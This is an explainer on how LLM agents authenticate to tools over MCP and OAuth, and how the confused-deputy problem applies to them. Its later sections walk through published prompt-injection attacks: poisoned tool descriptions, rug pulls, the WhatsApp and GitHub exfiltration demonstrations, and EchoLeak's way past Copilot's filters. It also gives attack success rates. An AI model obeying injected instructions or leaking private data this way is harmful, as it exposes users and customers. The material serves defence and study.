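# Authentication and tool permissions for LLM agents in enterprises

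## How agents call tools and what controls access

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell or a browser. The model alone produces only text, so without tools, users must open the document, create the ticket or send the email it suggests (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

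Companies want agents to take these steps inside their own systems, which hold customer records, contracts and source code. They therefore need to establish which agent is calling, on whose authority, and which actions it may take. Many of these connections now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that AI applications use to discover and call tools. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency called MCP the de facto standard and warned that its spread had outpaced the development of its security model.

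### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a company about a double charge. A support employee asks an assistant to read the ticket, look up the customer's account in a database and send a reply. The assistant has a tool for each step: `read_ticket`, `find_account` and `send_reply`.

The assistant's software first requests a list of tools from each tool server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the tool's parameters. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, gives the example of a weather tool named `get_weather`, which has a one-sentence description and one required parameter, a text string for the city or zip code. An entry for `read_ticket` would look much the same, with a ticket number in place of the city. The software then gives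 the model the entries from all the servers, along with the employee's request.

The model matches the request to the description of `read_ticket` and writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each parameter:

`{"name": "read_ticket", "arguments": {"ticket_id": "4821"}}`

So far nothing has happened in the ticket system. The application intercepts the call and passes it to the server that offers the tool. The server fetches ticket 4821 and returns its contents as text. The application then adds the result to the conversation, as the sample code in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows, and the model continues. It finds the customer's email address in the ticket and writes a second call, to `find_account`. After the account record comes back with the two payments, the model writes a third call, to `send_reply`. Errors come back the same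 way. If a date has the wrong format, the server returns a message saying so, and the model can correct the call and try again.

The employee named none of these tools. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on whatever is in its context. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the application show the user the inputs before sending them, but an application can omit both and still conform. The server receives the finished call without the conversation behind it, so it cannot determine why the model asked for ticket 4821 and not ticket 4822.

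### Clients, servers and where they run

The MCP client is the part of the AI application that sends tool calls to an MCP server, the program that offers the tools and executes the calls. An application runs a separate client for each server, so the support assistant might have one for the ticket system, one for the account database and one for mail.

A local server runs on the employee's machine. The client starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere, often on the service vendor's systems, and receives calls over HTTP. It typically serves many clients at once.

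Access control differs between the two. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* explains that a local server needs no authentication from the client, because the client launched it. The server runs with the rights of the employee's user account. It takes credentials for the systems it connects to from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. If the agent reaches the account database through a local server, the database may receive only a key, possibly one that the whole support team shares.

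A remote server can receive requests from anyone, so unless its contents are public, it needs a credential to verify who is calling. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client application's identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That identity is a label for debugging and compatibility, and it can't verify the caller because any program can copy it.

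### Authentication, authorisation and OAuth

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. The ticket server may authenticate a call as coming from the support employee's assistant and still have to refuse it, because support staff are not allowed to read the legal department's tickets. A shared database key, by contrast, gives access to whoever holds it without establishing who they are.

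For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, a family of standards for giving an application limited access to a service without sharing the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft version that MCP uses, lists the problems that arose when applications asked for the password. The application had to store it, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. To revoke one application's access, the user had to change the password, so all the others lost access too. Under OAuth, the user signs in at a separate service, and the application receives an access token, a credential that represents a specific set of permissions and usually expires soon.

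OAuth distinguishes four roles:

| Role | Function | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Can grant access to the data | The employee, in the usual account |
| Client | Requests access on the owner's behalf | The assistant's MCP client |
| Resource server | Holds the data and checks tokens | The ticket system's MCP server |
| Authorization server | Checks identity and consent, issues tokens | A sign-in service that the ticket system trusts |

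People often confuse the authorization server with the MCP server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer, who doesn't issue passports but decides who comes in.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Scope and audience limit the damage that a stolen or misused token can do. A scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as `tickets:read` for the support assistant. The audience is the one service for which the authorization server issued the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) explains that scope usually describes what access the client wants, but not where the client will use it.

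Under their standard, a client that requests several scopes at several services in one token is asking for every scope at every service. If the assistant needs to read the account database and write in the mail system, a single token with `read` and `write` for both services covers four permissions where the task needs two, and the surplus includes the right to change customers' accounts. Either service could also take a token issued for both and use it at the other. MCP servers must therefore reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for them. This rule applies only to servers that use MCP's authorization framework, which remains optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The process by which a client obtains its token was revised several times between June 2025 and July 2026.

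OAuth does not itself establish who the user is. For that, Hardt and colleagues point to OpenID Connect, a standard built on top of OAuth. In a company, the identity provider verifies who employees are when they sign in to their applications. With single sign-on, the support employee proves their identity once, to the identity provider, and the ticket and mail systems accept its signed confirmation instead of each keeping a password. When the employee leaves, an administrator can close one account instead of one in each system.

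An agent may still have access after the employee is dismissed. In OAuth, the authorization server evaluates the access policy when it creates a token, and after that the resource server only has to validate the token. If a token lasts an hour and the resource server does not check back with the authorization server, the assistant could keep reading tickets for most of an hour after the dismissal. Shorter token lifetimes reduce that time.

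Least privilege is the principle of giving a user or program only the permissions its present task needs. To handle the double charge, the assistant needs access to one ticket and one account, and permission to send one message to one address. Scopes are usually broader than that. `tickets:read` would ordinarily let the assistant open every ticket the employee can open. One practical reason to keep scopes broad is that users have to understand what they are consenting to, which is partly why Stack Overflow advises developers to group functions under a scope. A server can still tailor its tool list to the token, so that an assistant with read-only access isn't offered `send_reply`.

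### When the credential is valid and the request is not

These checks do not cover an older problem in computer security. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into machine code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

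No check failed. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but no way to state which it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf. One obvious fix, banning the billing file's name, would have left other sensitive files exposed. Another, banning the whole directory, would have blocked users who had a right to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

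The support assistant is also a deputy. It holds the employee's access to tickets, accounts and mail, and it reads customers' text in the same context as the employee's request. If a customer's ticket includes a sentence asking for another customer's account details, the model may follow it as if the employee had typed it. This is called prompt injection, where a model follows instructions placed in material it reads. The resulting `find_account` call carries a valid token with the right scope and audience, and the employee is entitled to look up both accounts. Nothing in the call shows that the request came from the customer. From 2025, researchers published working attacks of this kind through both tool outputs and tool descriptions, which enter the context by the same route.

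The assistant's position is in some ways worse than the compiler's. Tymshare's user had an account on the machine and ran the compiler personally, while the customer only needs to be able to write to support. The compiler also took the user's input in one known place, the file name, whereas any passage in a model's context can influence any argument of any later call.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not name that file as the output. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates names from authority, as Tymshare's system did, with the ticket number in the arguments and the permission in the token. Under the MCP specification's guidance, identifiers confer no rights, and servers should check the caller's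 authorisation on every call. That check stops callers who lack access, but the support employee has access. An assistant that held a capability for only one account could not fetch another customer's record, whatever the ticket contained. The difficulty is choosing the account, because the employee never specified one and the assistant worked it out from the ticket, which should not be trusted.

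### What changes at work

Someone who connects an assistant to a personal mailbox owns the data and consents to the access, so they can accept the risk that the assistant has broader access than expected. A support employee can click the same consent button, but the account records belong to the company and describe its customers. OAuth defines the resource owner as whoever can grant access, and an employer has good reason to want that power for itself. It needs to decide which assistants may reach which servers, withdraw access when an employee changes jobs or a vendor has a breach, and find out afterwards who read a particular record.

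The last of these depends on passing the employee's identity through every call in the chain. Stack Overflow notes that a server should have different capabilities when acting for an administrator than when acting for an ordinary user, and that the systems behind the server must receive this information. If the server instead queries the account database with a single shared key, the database will log that key for every lookup, regardless of which employee asked or whether an agent was involved.

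In May 2026 the NSA found that many deployments fell short of this standard. Many implementations had no authentication, and those that had it often did not distinguish users who may read data from users who may change or delete it. Many kept no logs or recorded only minimal operational data. A server that a user had approved could often gain new capabilities without being approved again. The July 2026 revision later tightened the rules for servers that use authorisation but did not require any server to use it.

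Employers are also unaware of some agents. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. Developers adopt such tools early, so the share in a support department is probably lower. But an employer cannot audit or revoke the access of a server it does not know about, and a local server runs with all the rights of the employee who installed it.

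## November 2024 to May 2025: tool servers without standard authentication

Anthropic released MCP with rules for listing and calling tools, but the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification of 5 November 2024 left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol. Its designers wrote that they were considering ways to add both, and in the meantime clients and servers could agree on custom schemes. Clients and servers from different companies therefore had no common scheme, and a server that required a credential worked only with clients whose developers had added support for its scheme.

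### A protocol for local servers

The lack of standard authentication mattered little to the first users. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, later recounted that people downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own workstations. The participant who started *Authentication*, a discussion on the project's GitHub pages, called authentication "essentially a solved problem" for local servers, because a developer could write the credentials into the server itself. Remote servers were harder, since every service had its own form of credential. A maintainer replied that the team had not thought about authentication enough to add it to the specification, but had sketched a design and found it very similar to OAuth. Another participant, who wanted to share a hosted server with a team, concluded that the only immediate solution was to authenticate users through a proxy in front of it.

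David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, the Anthropic engineers who created MCP, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025) that the idea grew out of Soria Parra's frustration at copying text between Claude's desktop application and a code editor. Without a shared protocol, every AI application needs its own connection to every service, so ten applications and twenty services need 200 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and service implements it once, for a total of 30 implementations. This only reduces the work if many people write servers, so the first design principle in the MCP architecture document was that "servers should be extremely easy to build". The document assigned consent and security policy to the host application, the program that contains the clients.

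The two engineers also argued that mistakes in a protocol are hard to undo, because removing a feature breaks the software that relies on it. They preferred to add only what they were certain about and let developers improvise until a consensus emerged. When an interviewer asked about finer scopes, such as letting an assistant read only certain kinds of email, they wanted to see a practical example that the existing design could not handle. They said that with local servers you could "do whatever you want anyway".

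This is a good argument for leaving out most features, but it is weaker for authentication, because improvised credentials are also hard to withdraw. If a company's developers have copied a database key onto a hundred laptops, replacing the key breaks the set-up on each one.

### Where the keys went

Local servers took their credentials for other systems from environment variables or from third-party libraries embedded in the server, both of which the Model Context Protocol tutorial on authorisation permits. The credential was often an API key, a string that a service accepts as proof of access to an account. One of the Latent Space hosts described pasting such a key into the command that starts the server. Desktop applications commonly keep these commands and the environment variables to pass on in a configuration file. If the support assistant ran this way, every support employee's laptop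 would hold the keys to the account database and the mail system in plain text.

*Back to the Future* (2026), by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains what is wrong with this and related habits. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and conversations with industry, but did not measure how common each habit is. They were writing about agents in general, not only those that use MCP.

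Sharing credentials undermines accountability. When a support employee gives the assistant a personal password or key, the account database records both users' actions under the employee's name. If its log shows that the employee opened 400 customer records, an investigator can't tell whether the employee opened them, the assistant opened them on request, or the assistant opened them after reading a ticket containing malicious instructions. Fisher and Galluzzo consider this especially serious where organisations need non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action, as with payments and health records.

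A static API key, which stays the same until someone replaces it, does not prove identity. It also tends to give access to everything the service offers, so an assistant that only needs to look up accounts may be able to delete them. A long-lived bearer token can at least carry scopes, which limit what it can be used for. NIST warns that people often leave both kinds of credential unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Many agents run only briefly, and their credentials should expire when they finish. An assistant may need the database for two minutes to resolve a double charge, but the key in its configuration file still works months later.

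An agent running locally under an employee's account can impersonate the employee, and better keys would not solve this problem. Unless it is confined, a server installed to read one folder can open any file that the employee can, including the configuration file with the other servers' keys. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that local agents will persist and recommend running them in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs they can reach.

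None of these faults is new, as Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge. Developers' scripts have used static keys for decades. But a script makes only the calls its author wrote, whereas an agent may try several ways to reach a goal and use data or tools that nobody expected it to use. It may also find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. A key with excessive permissions is therefore riskier when an agent uses it, even if nobody is attacking the company.

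### The first OAuth framework

The revision of 26 March 2025 gave MCP its first standard authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the framework as a major change since the launch, along with a new way of sending messages to remote servers over HTTP.

Under the Model Context Protocol framework, a remote server had to reject any request with an invalid or expired token. To get a token, the client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. After the user signs in, the browser returns with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for the token. The framework required every client to protect this exchange with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client creates a secret, sends a scrambled form of it with the first request, and reveals the original when it presents the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.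 The authorization server also had to use encrypted connections and could return the code only to the user's own machine or to an encrypted web address. The framework recommended that tokens expire but didn't require it, so a server could issue tokens that lasted indefinitely and still conform.

The framework left most existing set-ups alone. The Model Context Protocol text made authorisation optional and advised local servers against using the framework.

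Even a conforming remote server could depend on a static key. In the Latent Space interview, MCP's creators described a server whose sign-in page is a text box for an API key, and they considered this a valid OAuth flow, though not an ideal one. This keeps the key out of the client, but the server still has to store it, and the service behind the server receives the same credential, with the same permissions and nothing to identify the agent.

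### Every tool server an authorization server

On 3 April 2025, eight days after the revision, Aaron Parecki published an objection, *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025). Parecki is an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft and director of identity standards at Okta, which sells sign-in services to businesses. He explained that the problem was in discovery, the step in which a client finds out where to send the user to sign in. The designers wanted a client to need only the tool server's address to start. The client therefore looked for the authorization server's description at that address, which in effect forced the tool server to be an authorization server as well.

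OAuth allows one system to fill both roles, and many large consumer services are built that way. But one role is much harder than the other. A tool server that only checks tokens can often use off-the-shelf software. A developer who wanted to offer three functions for reading tickets now also had to handle sign-in, consent and client registration, even though the protocol's first principle was that servers should be easy to build.

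The rule duplicated work that a company's identity provider already did, such as enforcing multi-factor authentication and controlling which employees can use which applications. A company with twenty tool servers, each issuing its own tokens, would have to connect its identity provider to twenty authorization servers and secure each one. If a developer left one tool server unconnected, a dismissed employee might keep access to it after losing access to everything else.

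Parecki thought that critics exaggerated the burden, and pointed to PayPal. The authorization server for PayPal's MCP server immediately redirects users to PayPal's ordinary sign-in page instead of showing its own. An application that already supports single sign-on can do the same, so that employees sign in through their company's identity provider as usual. This helps less when a company builds an internal server over a database, because there may be no existing sign-in to redirect to.

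The remedy was a small change to discovery in which the tool server would publish a file naming its authorization server, which could then be a separate system. A standard for such files, Protected Resource Metadata, was nearly finished. It came out on 23 April 2025, and MCP adopted it that June. Parecki wanted each tool server to still have a corresponding authorization server, whose tokens only that tool server would accept. For example, a token for PayPal's tool server should not also work on PayPal's regular API. He did not want tool servers to accept tokens directly from a company's identity provider, which others had proposed.

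The framework strongly recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client application registers itself with an authorization server that is new to it. Parecki compared such a client to an email program, whose makers can't register it in advance with every mail server. But an open registration service has to accept requests from anyone, and it keeps no reliable record of who developed the client. Parecki expected most commercial services to refuse open registration for their main interfaces, but thought they could reasonably allow it on an authorization server that served only MCP.

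The other difficulty was consent, because under OAuth an employee who uses three assistants with ten tool servers may have to give approval thirty times. Parecki wanted an administrator to approve such connections for the whole company instead, and MCP began adopting this approach in November 2025.

### Two ordinary software failures

A server can identify its caller correctly and still return another customer's data. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI applications could read and update its customers' projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown users information from other organisations' accounts. The bug appears to have been there since the release, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that reproduced parts of Asana's notice to customers.

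SANS NewsBites (2025), a security newsletter, attributed the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access control. Users could reach data in other customers' accounts, though only the types of data their permissions covered. OAuth would not necessarily have prevented this, because a valid token can identify the user and the permitted types of data, but the server's code has to limit each query to the user's organisation.

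TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* (2025) reported that the incident affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. It could have exposed project details, discussions and uploaded files. TechRadar described a month of leaks, but Asana mentioned only potential exposure in its notice and ruled out a hack. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana kept the server offline until 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect deliberately. It also offered them logs and asked them to delete any data that was not theirs.

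The second failure was in the MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing and debugging servers. Its interface sends requests to a proxy, a program that can start MCP servers on the developer's machine. In versions before 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate these requests, so anyone able to send it one could run commands on that machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's record of the vulnerability, rates it critical, at 9.4 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable and dates the advisory to 13 June 2025. About two months earlier, one of the Latent Space hosts had recommended the Inspector to listeners as a way to spot security problems in servers.

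The usual reason for skipping authentication is that a local server and the client that launched it communicate over a private channel. That reason did not apply to the Inspector's proxy, which accepted requests from outside the channel. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. According to the tool's documentation, *MCP Inspector*, the proxy now generates a random token each time it starts and by default requires the interface to send it. The documentation still warns developers not to expose the proxy to untrusted networks, because it can start programs on their machines.

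## 2025: attacks through tool descriptions and tool outputs

Asana and the MCP project could fix their failures by correcting code. In the same months, researchers published attacks on agents whose servers had no bugs and whose credentials were valid. The attacks used prompt injection, which only required getting text into the model's context.

### Ways into the model's context

The simplest attack places instructions in content that a tool returns, such as a ticket, a web page or a bug report. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never prompts the model directly.

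Attackers can also use tool descriptions, which the model reads before anyone calls a tool. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, gave the name "tool poisoning" to instructions that an attacker hides in a description. They noted that the model receives the whole description, while the application often shows the user only a short version.

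They tried this on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also read a private login key and the configuration file with the credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and passed both to the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid most of the input. Any server whose description the model read could therefore obtain keys stored in plain text on the user's laptop.

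A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses other tools. In a second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted mail server and a hostile server. The hostile server's tool description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The hostile tool itself never had to run. A few weeks later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presented a poisoned description that stays inactive until the user types a common phrase, then makes the model forward the conversation so far to the attacker.

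Reading a tool's description before installing a server helps only if the description stays the same. Some clients required approval only at installation and did not alert the user to later changes. A server's operator could therefore get a harmless tool approved and then replace its description with a malicious one. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to software packages that become malicious after people rely on them. One remedy is pinning, in which the client records the approved definition and rejects any other.

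Tool and server names can also be misleading. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's risks, lists tool name collisions and servers that imitate trusted ones. Suppose the support assistant is connected to the company's mail system and to an impostor server, and both offer a tool named `send_reply`. Unless the application keeps the two tools apart, a call meant for the mail system may go to the impostor. If the client handles tokens properly, the impostor won't receive the mail system's token, but it will receive the text of the reply and the customer's address.

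Malicious MCP servers can reach users through unsafe installation practices. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. They also identified packages with near-identical names as a common danger. The survey did not count actual attacks.

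### WhatsApp: a second server, then a single message

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined several of these techniques. The agent had a trusted MCP server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages, and a server controlled by the attacker that offered what looked like a trivia tool. The second time the attacker's server started, it gave the tool a new description that changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

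The attack involved only the user's own WhatsApp credentials, which the trusted server used as intended. It required permission both to read past chats and to send messages to any number. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the agent read the messages after decryption. Sandboxing the hostile server would not have helped either, because that server only had to supply a tool description.

Cursor showed a confirmation dialog before sending the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number. The message field showed a short greeting, and the stolen text was beyond the field's visible edge.

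Two days after publication, Invariant added an experiment with no hostile server, in which the attacker controlled only one incoming WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder than the one through a tool description, and the researchers had to adapt the message's text to its surroundings. They suggested that training may lead models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. They did not report any changes by WhatsApp, Cursor or the developers of the WhatsApp server.

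### GitHub: a bug report that reached private code

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* applied the same idea to GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software in repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The researchers set up a demonstration account with public and private repositories and filed an issue containing malicious instructions for the agent on a public one. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The information included the fictional owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

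The outsider controlled only the text of the issue. The server used the owner's GitHub credentials, and *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) explains that the agent could reach private data because it worked on the user's account. The leak was possible only because one session could both read private repositories and write to a public one. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching them.

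Invariant found no flaw in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. GitHub did reduce the risk, though its announcements do not mention Invariant's work. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block those that exposed secrets such as access tokens, unless the user chose to proceed. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably not have blocked Invariant's leak, because a salary is not the kind of secret it detects.

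A second announcement by GitHub (2025), in December, described changes that addressed the cause more directly. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues by default. An optional lockdown mode also withholds public content written by people who don't have permission to change the repository. This should keep strangers' issues away from the agent, but strangers also write most of the useful bug reports on many public projects, so a team can't use the mode for an agent that sorts those reports.

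Lockdown mode later had an access-control bug. When several users shared the server over HTTP, some versions ran the mode's checks with the credentials of whichever user had authenticated first, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026).

### EchoLeak: one email to an employee

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. It retrieves this material through Microsoft's own interfaces rather than MCP. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how his team at the security company Aim used this retrieval to steal data.

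The attack required one email to the employee, which anyone could send from any address. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer made the employee's browser automatically request an image, and that request carried internal data to the attacker.

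Copilot used the employee's valid access throughout, which let it combine a stranger's email with confidential material in one context. The automatic image request could then send the data out. Ravia compared the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach protected files, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

Microsoft had several safeguards. A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the email was worded as ordinary instructions to its human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed some ways of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) called the result a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms.

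Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. However, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email, which would seem to have blocked this route.

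### Demonstrations and real victims

All three cases are researchers' demonstrations. Invariant attacked set-ups it had prepared for the purpose. Aim attacked a product that companies were using, and the title of the *EchoLeak* case study calls the exploit "real-world" in that sense. But according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Both research teams worked for companies that sell defences against such attacks, though this does not make the demonstrations less sound.

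The cases show that these attacks were possible but don't measure how often criminals used them. A lack of known victims would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may leave only ordinary log entries. In the GitHub case, the log would show the owner's account reading its own repositories and proposing a change to one of them.

### What the ticket server sees

The support assistant is open to the same attack. A fraudster's ticket can lead it to look up another customer and include that customer's home address in the reply. The account server accepts the `find_account` call because the token is valid and the employee is allowed to open the record.

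The assistant then calls `send_reply`. The message goes to the person who wrote the ticket, as a reply normally would, and nothing about it would cause the mail server to reject it.

The authorization server issued the token before the assistant read the ticket, so the token cannot show that the employee never wanted the second customer's record. Stronger sign-in or shorter token lifetimes would make the token harder to steal, but the fraudster doesn't need to steal it. A permission limited to the ticket author's own account would stop the lookup.

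A poisoned description gets around the audience check in a similar way. Suppose the support team adds a translation server whose description contains instructions to redirect outgoing mail. That server never receives a token for the mail system, which is how OAuth is designed to work, but the attack doesn't require one because the assistant uses its own token to send the redirected message.

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, connected Invariant's findings to the confused deputy problem. He warned against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three because its job is to consult customer records, read strangers' messages and reply to them.

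### Measuring the attacks in *Breaking the Protocol*

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios to measure how often such attacks succeed and whether MCP itself makes them more successful. They adapted 312 of these from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing sets of security tests for agents, and wrote the other 137 themselves.

The agents used four ordinary MCP servers, for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and a fifth the researchers built for attacks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP, and injected the same text.

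| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a file or record that the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instructions in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| A server's own request to the client's model | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The last type of attack used sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. None of the three applications examined showed users that such a request came from a server.

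The abstract gives the increase in attack success rate from MCP as 23–41%, but these are percentage points, and the smallest increase in the results is 16.6 points. It is not obvious why MCP should double the success rate, because with direct function calls the results of different tools normally end up in one context too. The experiment did not isolate which part of the protocol was responsible. The paper lists hijacking, data theft and persistence across sessions as the attacker's goals, but gives no explicit rule for scoring an attack as successful.

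A widely repeated figure, that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time with five connected servers, comes from this study. The researchers connected between one and five servers, one of which the attacker controlled. Success rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five, the attack also spread to other servers' operations in 72.4% of cases. These figures assume that the user has already connected a hostile server, so they don't measure the chance that a company with five servers will suffer a breach. The models tested were also about two years old by late 2026.

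The study also tested separating the servers. Requiring user approval for any flow of data between servers lowered the attack success rate from 61.3% to 31.7% and task completion from 94.2% to 87.4%. Banning such flows completely lowered the attack success rate to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%.

Maloyan and Namiot then proposed AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that adds signed certificates for servers and labels for the origin of requests. It reduced the overall success rate of attacks to 12.4%. For attacks across servers, they reported 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban, even though the extension by default only asks for the user's approval. The paper doesn't explain this, and its results assume that users read approval requests carefully. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came through content that the agent had retrieved legitimately, such as a customer's ticket. The researchers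 concluded that no change to the protocol could solve that part of the problem.

### Injection rates for 2026 models

Newer models resist far more of these attacks. Support assistants mostly face indirect injection, in which malicious text reaches the model through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these attacks succeeded an average of 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across OpenAI's test environments, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI updated these results in August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the version with the highest rate for indirect injection.

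In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect prompt injection attacks and 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate of 0.41% from the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. This test used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

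These percentages can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ in their attacks, settings and number of attempts. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

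The success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. In that case, about 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. Some scenarios evidently resist repeated attempts much better than others, so a company can't use an average rate to predict how its own agent will fare.

A low score may also reflect an easy test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so these tests could no longer reveal much difference. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the older tests missed.

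Anyone can open a support ticket, so an attacker can make as many attempts on the support assistant as they want. If GPT-6 Sol's average applied to the assistant, about three in a hundred hostile tickets would succeed. Each success could expose a customer's record through calls that the servers correctly accept.

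## 2025 onwards: limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

A support assistant has to read tickets written by strangers. Its developers can train the model to ignore instructions in a ticket, filter the ticket before the model reads it, or restrict what the assistant can do after reading it.

### Training models and filtering their input

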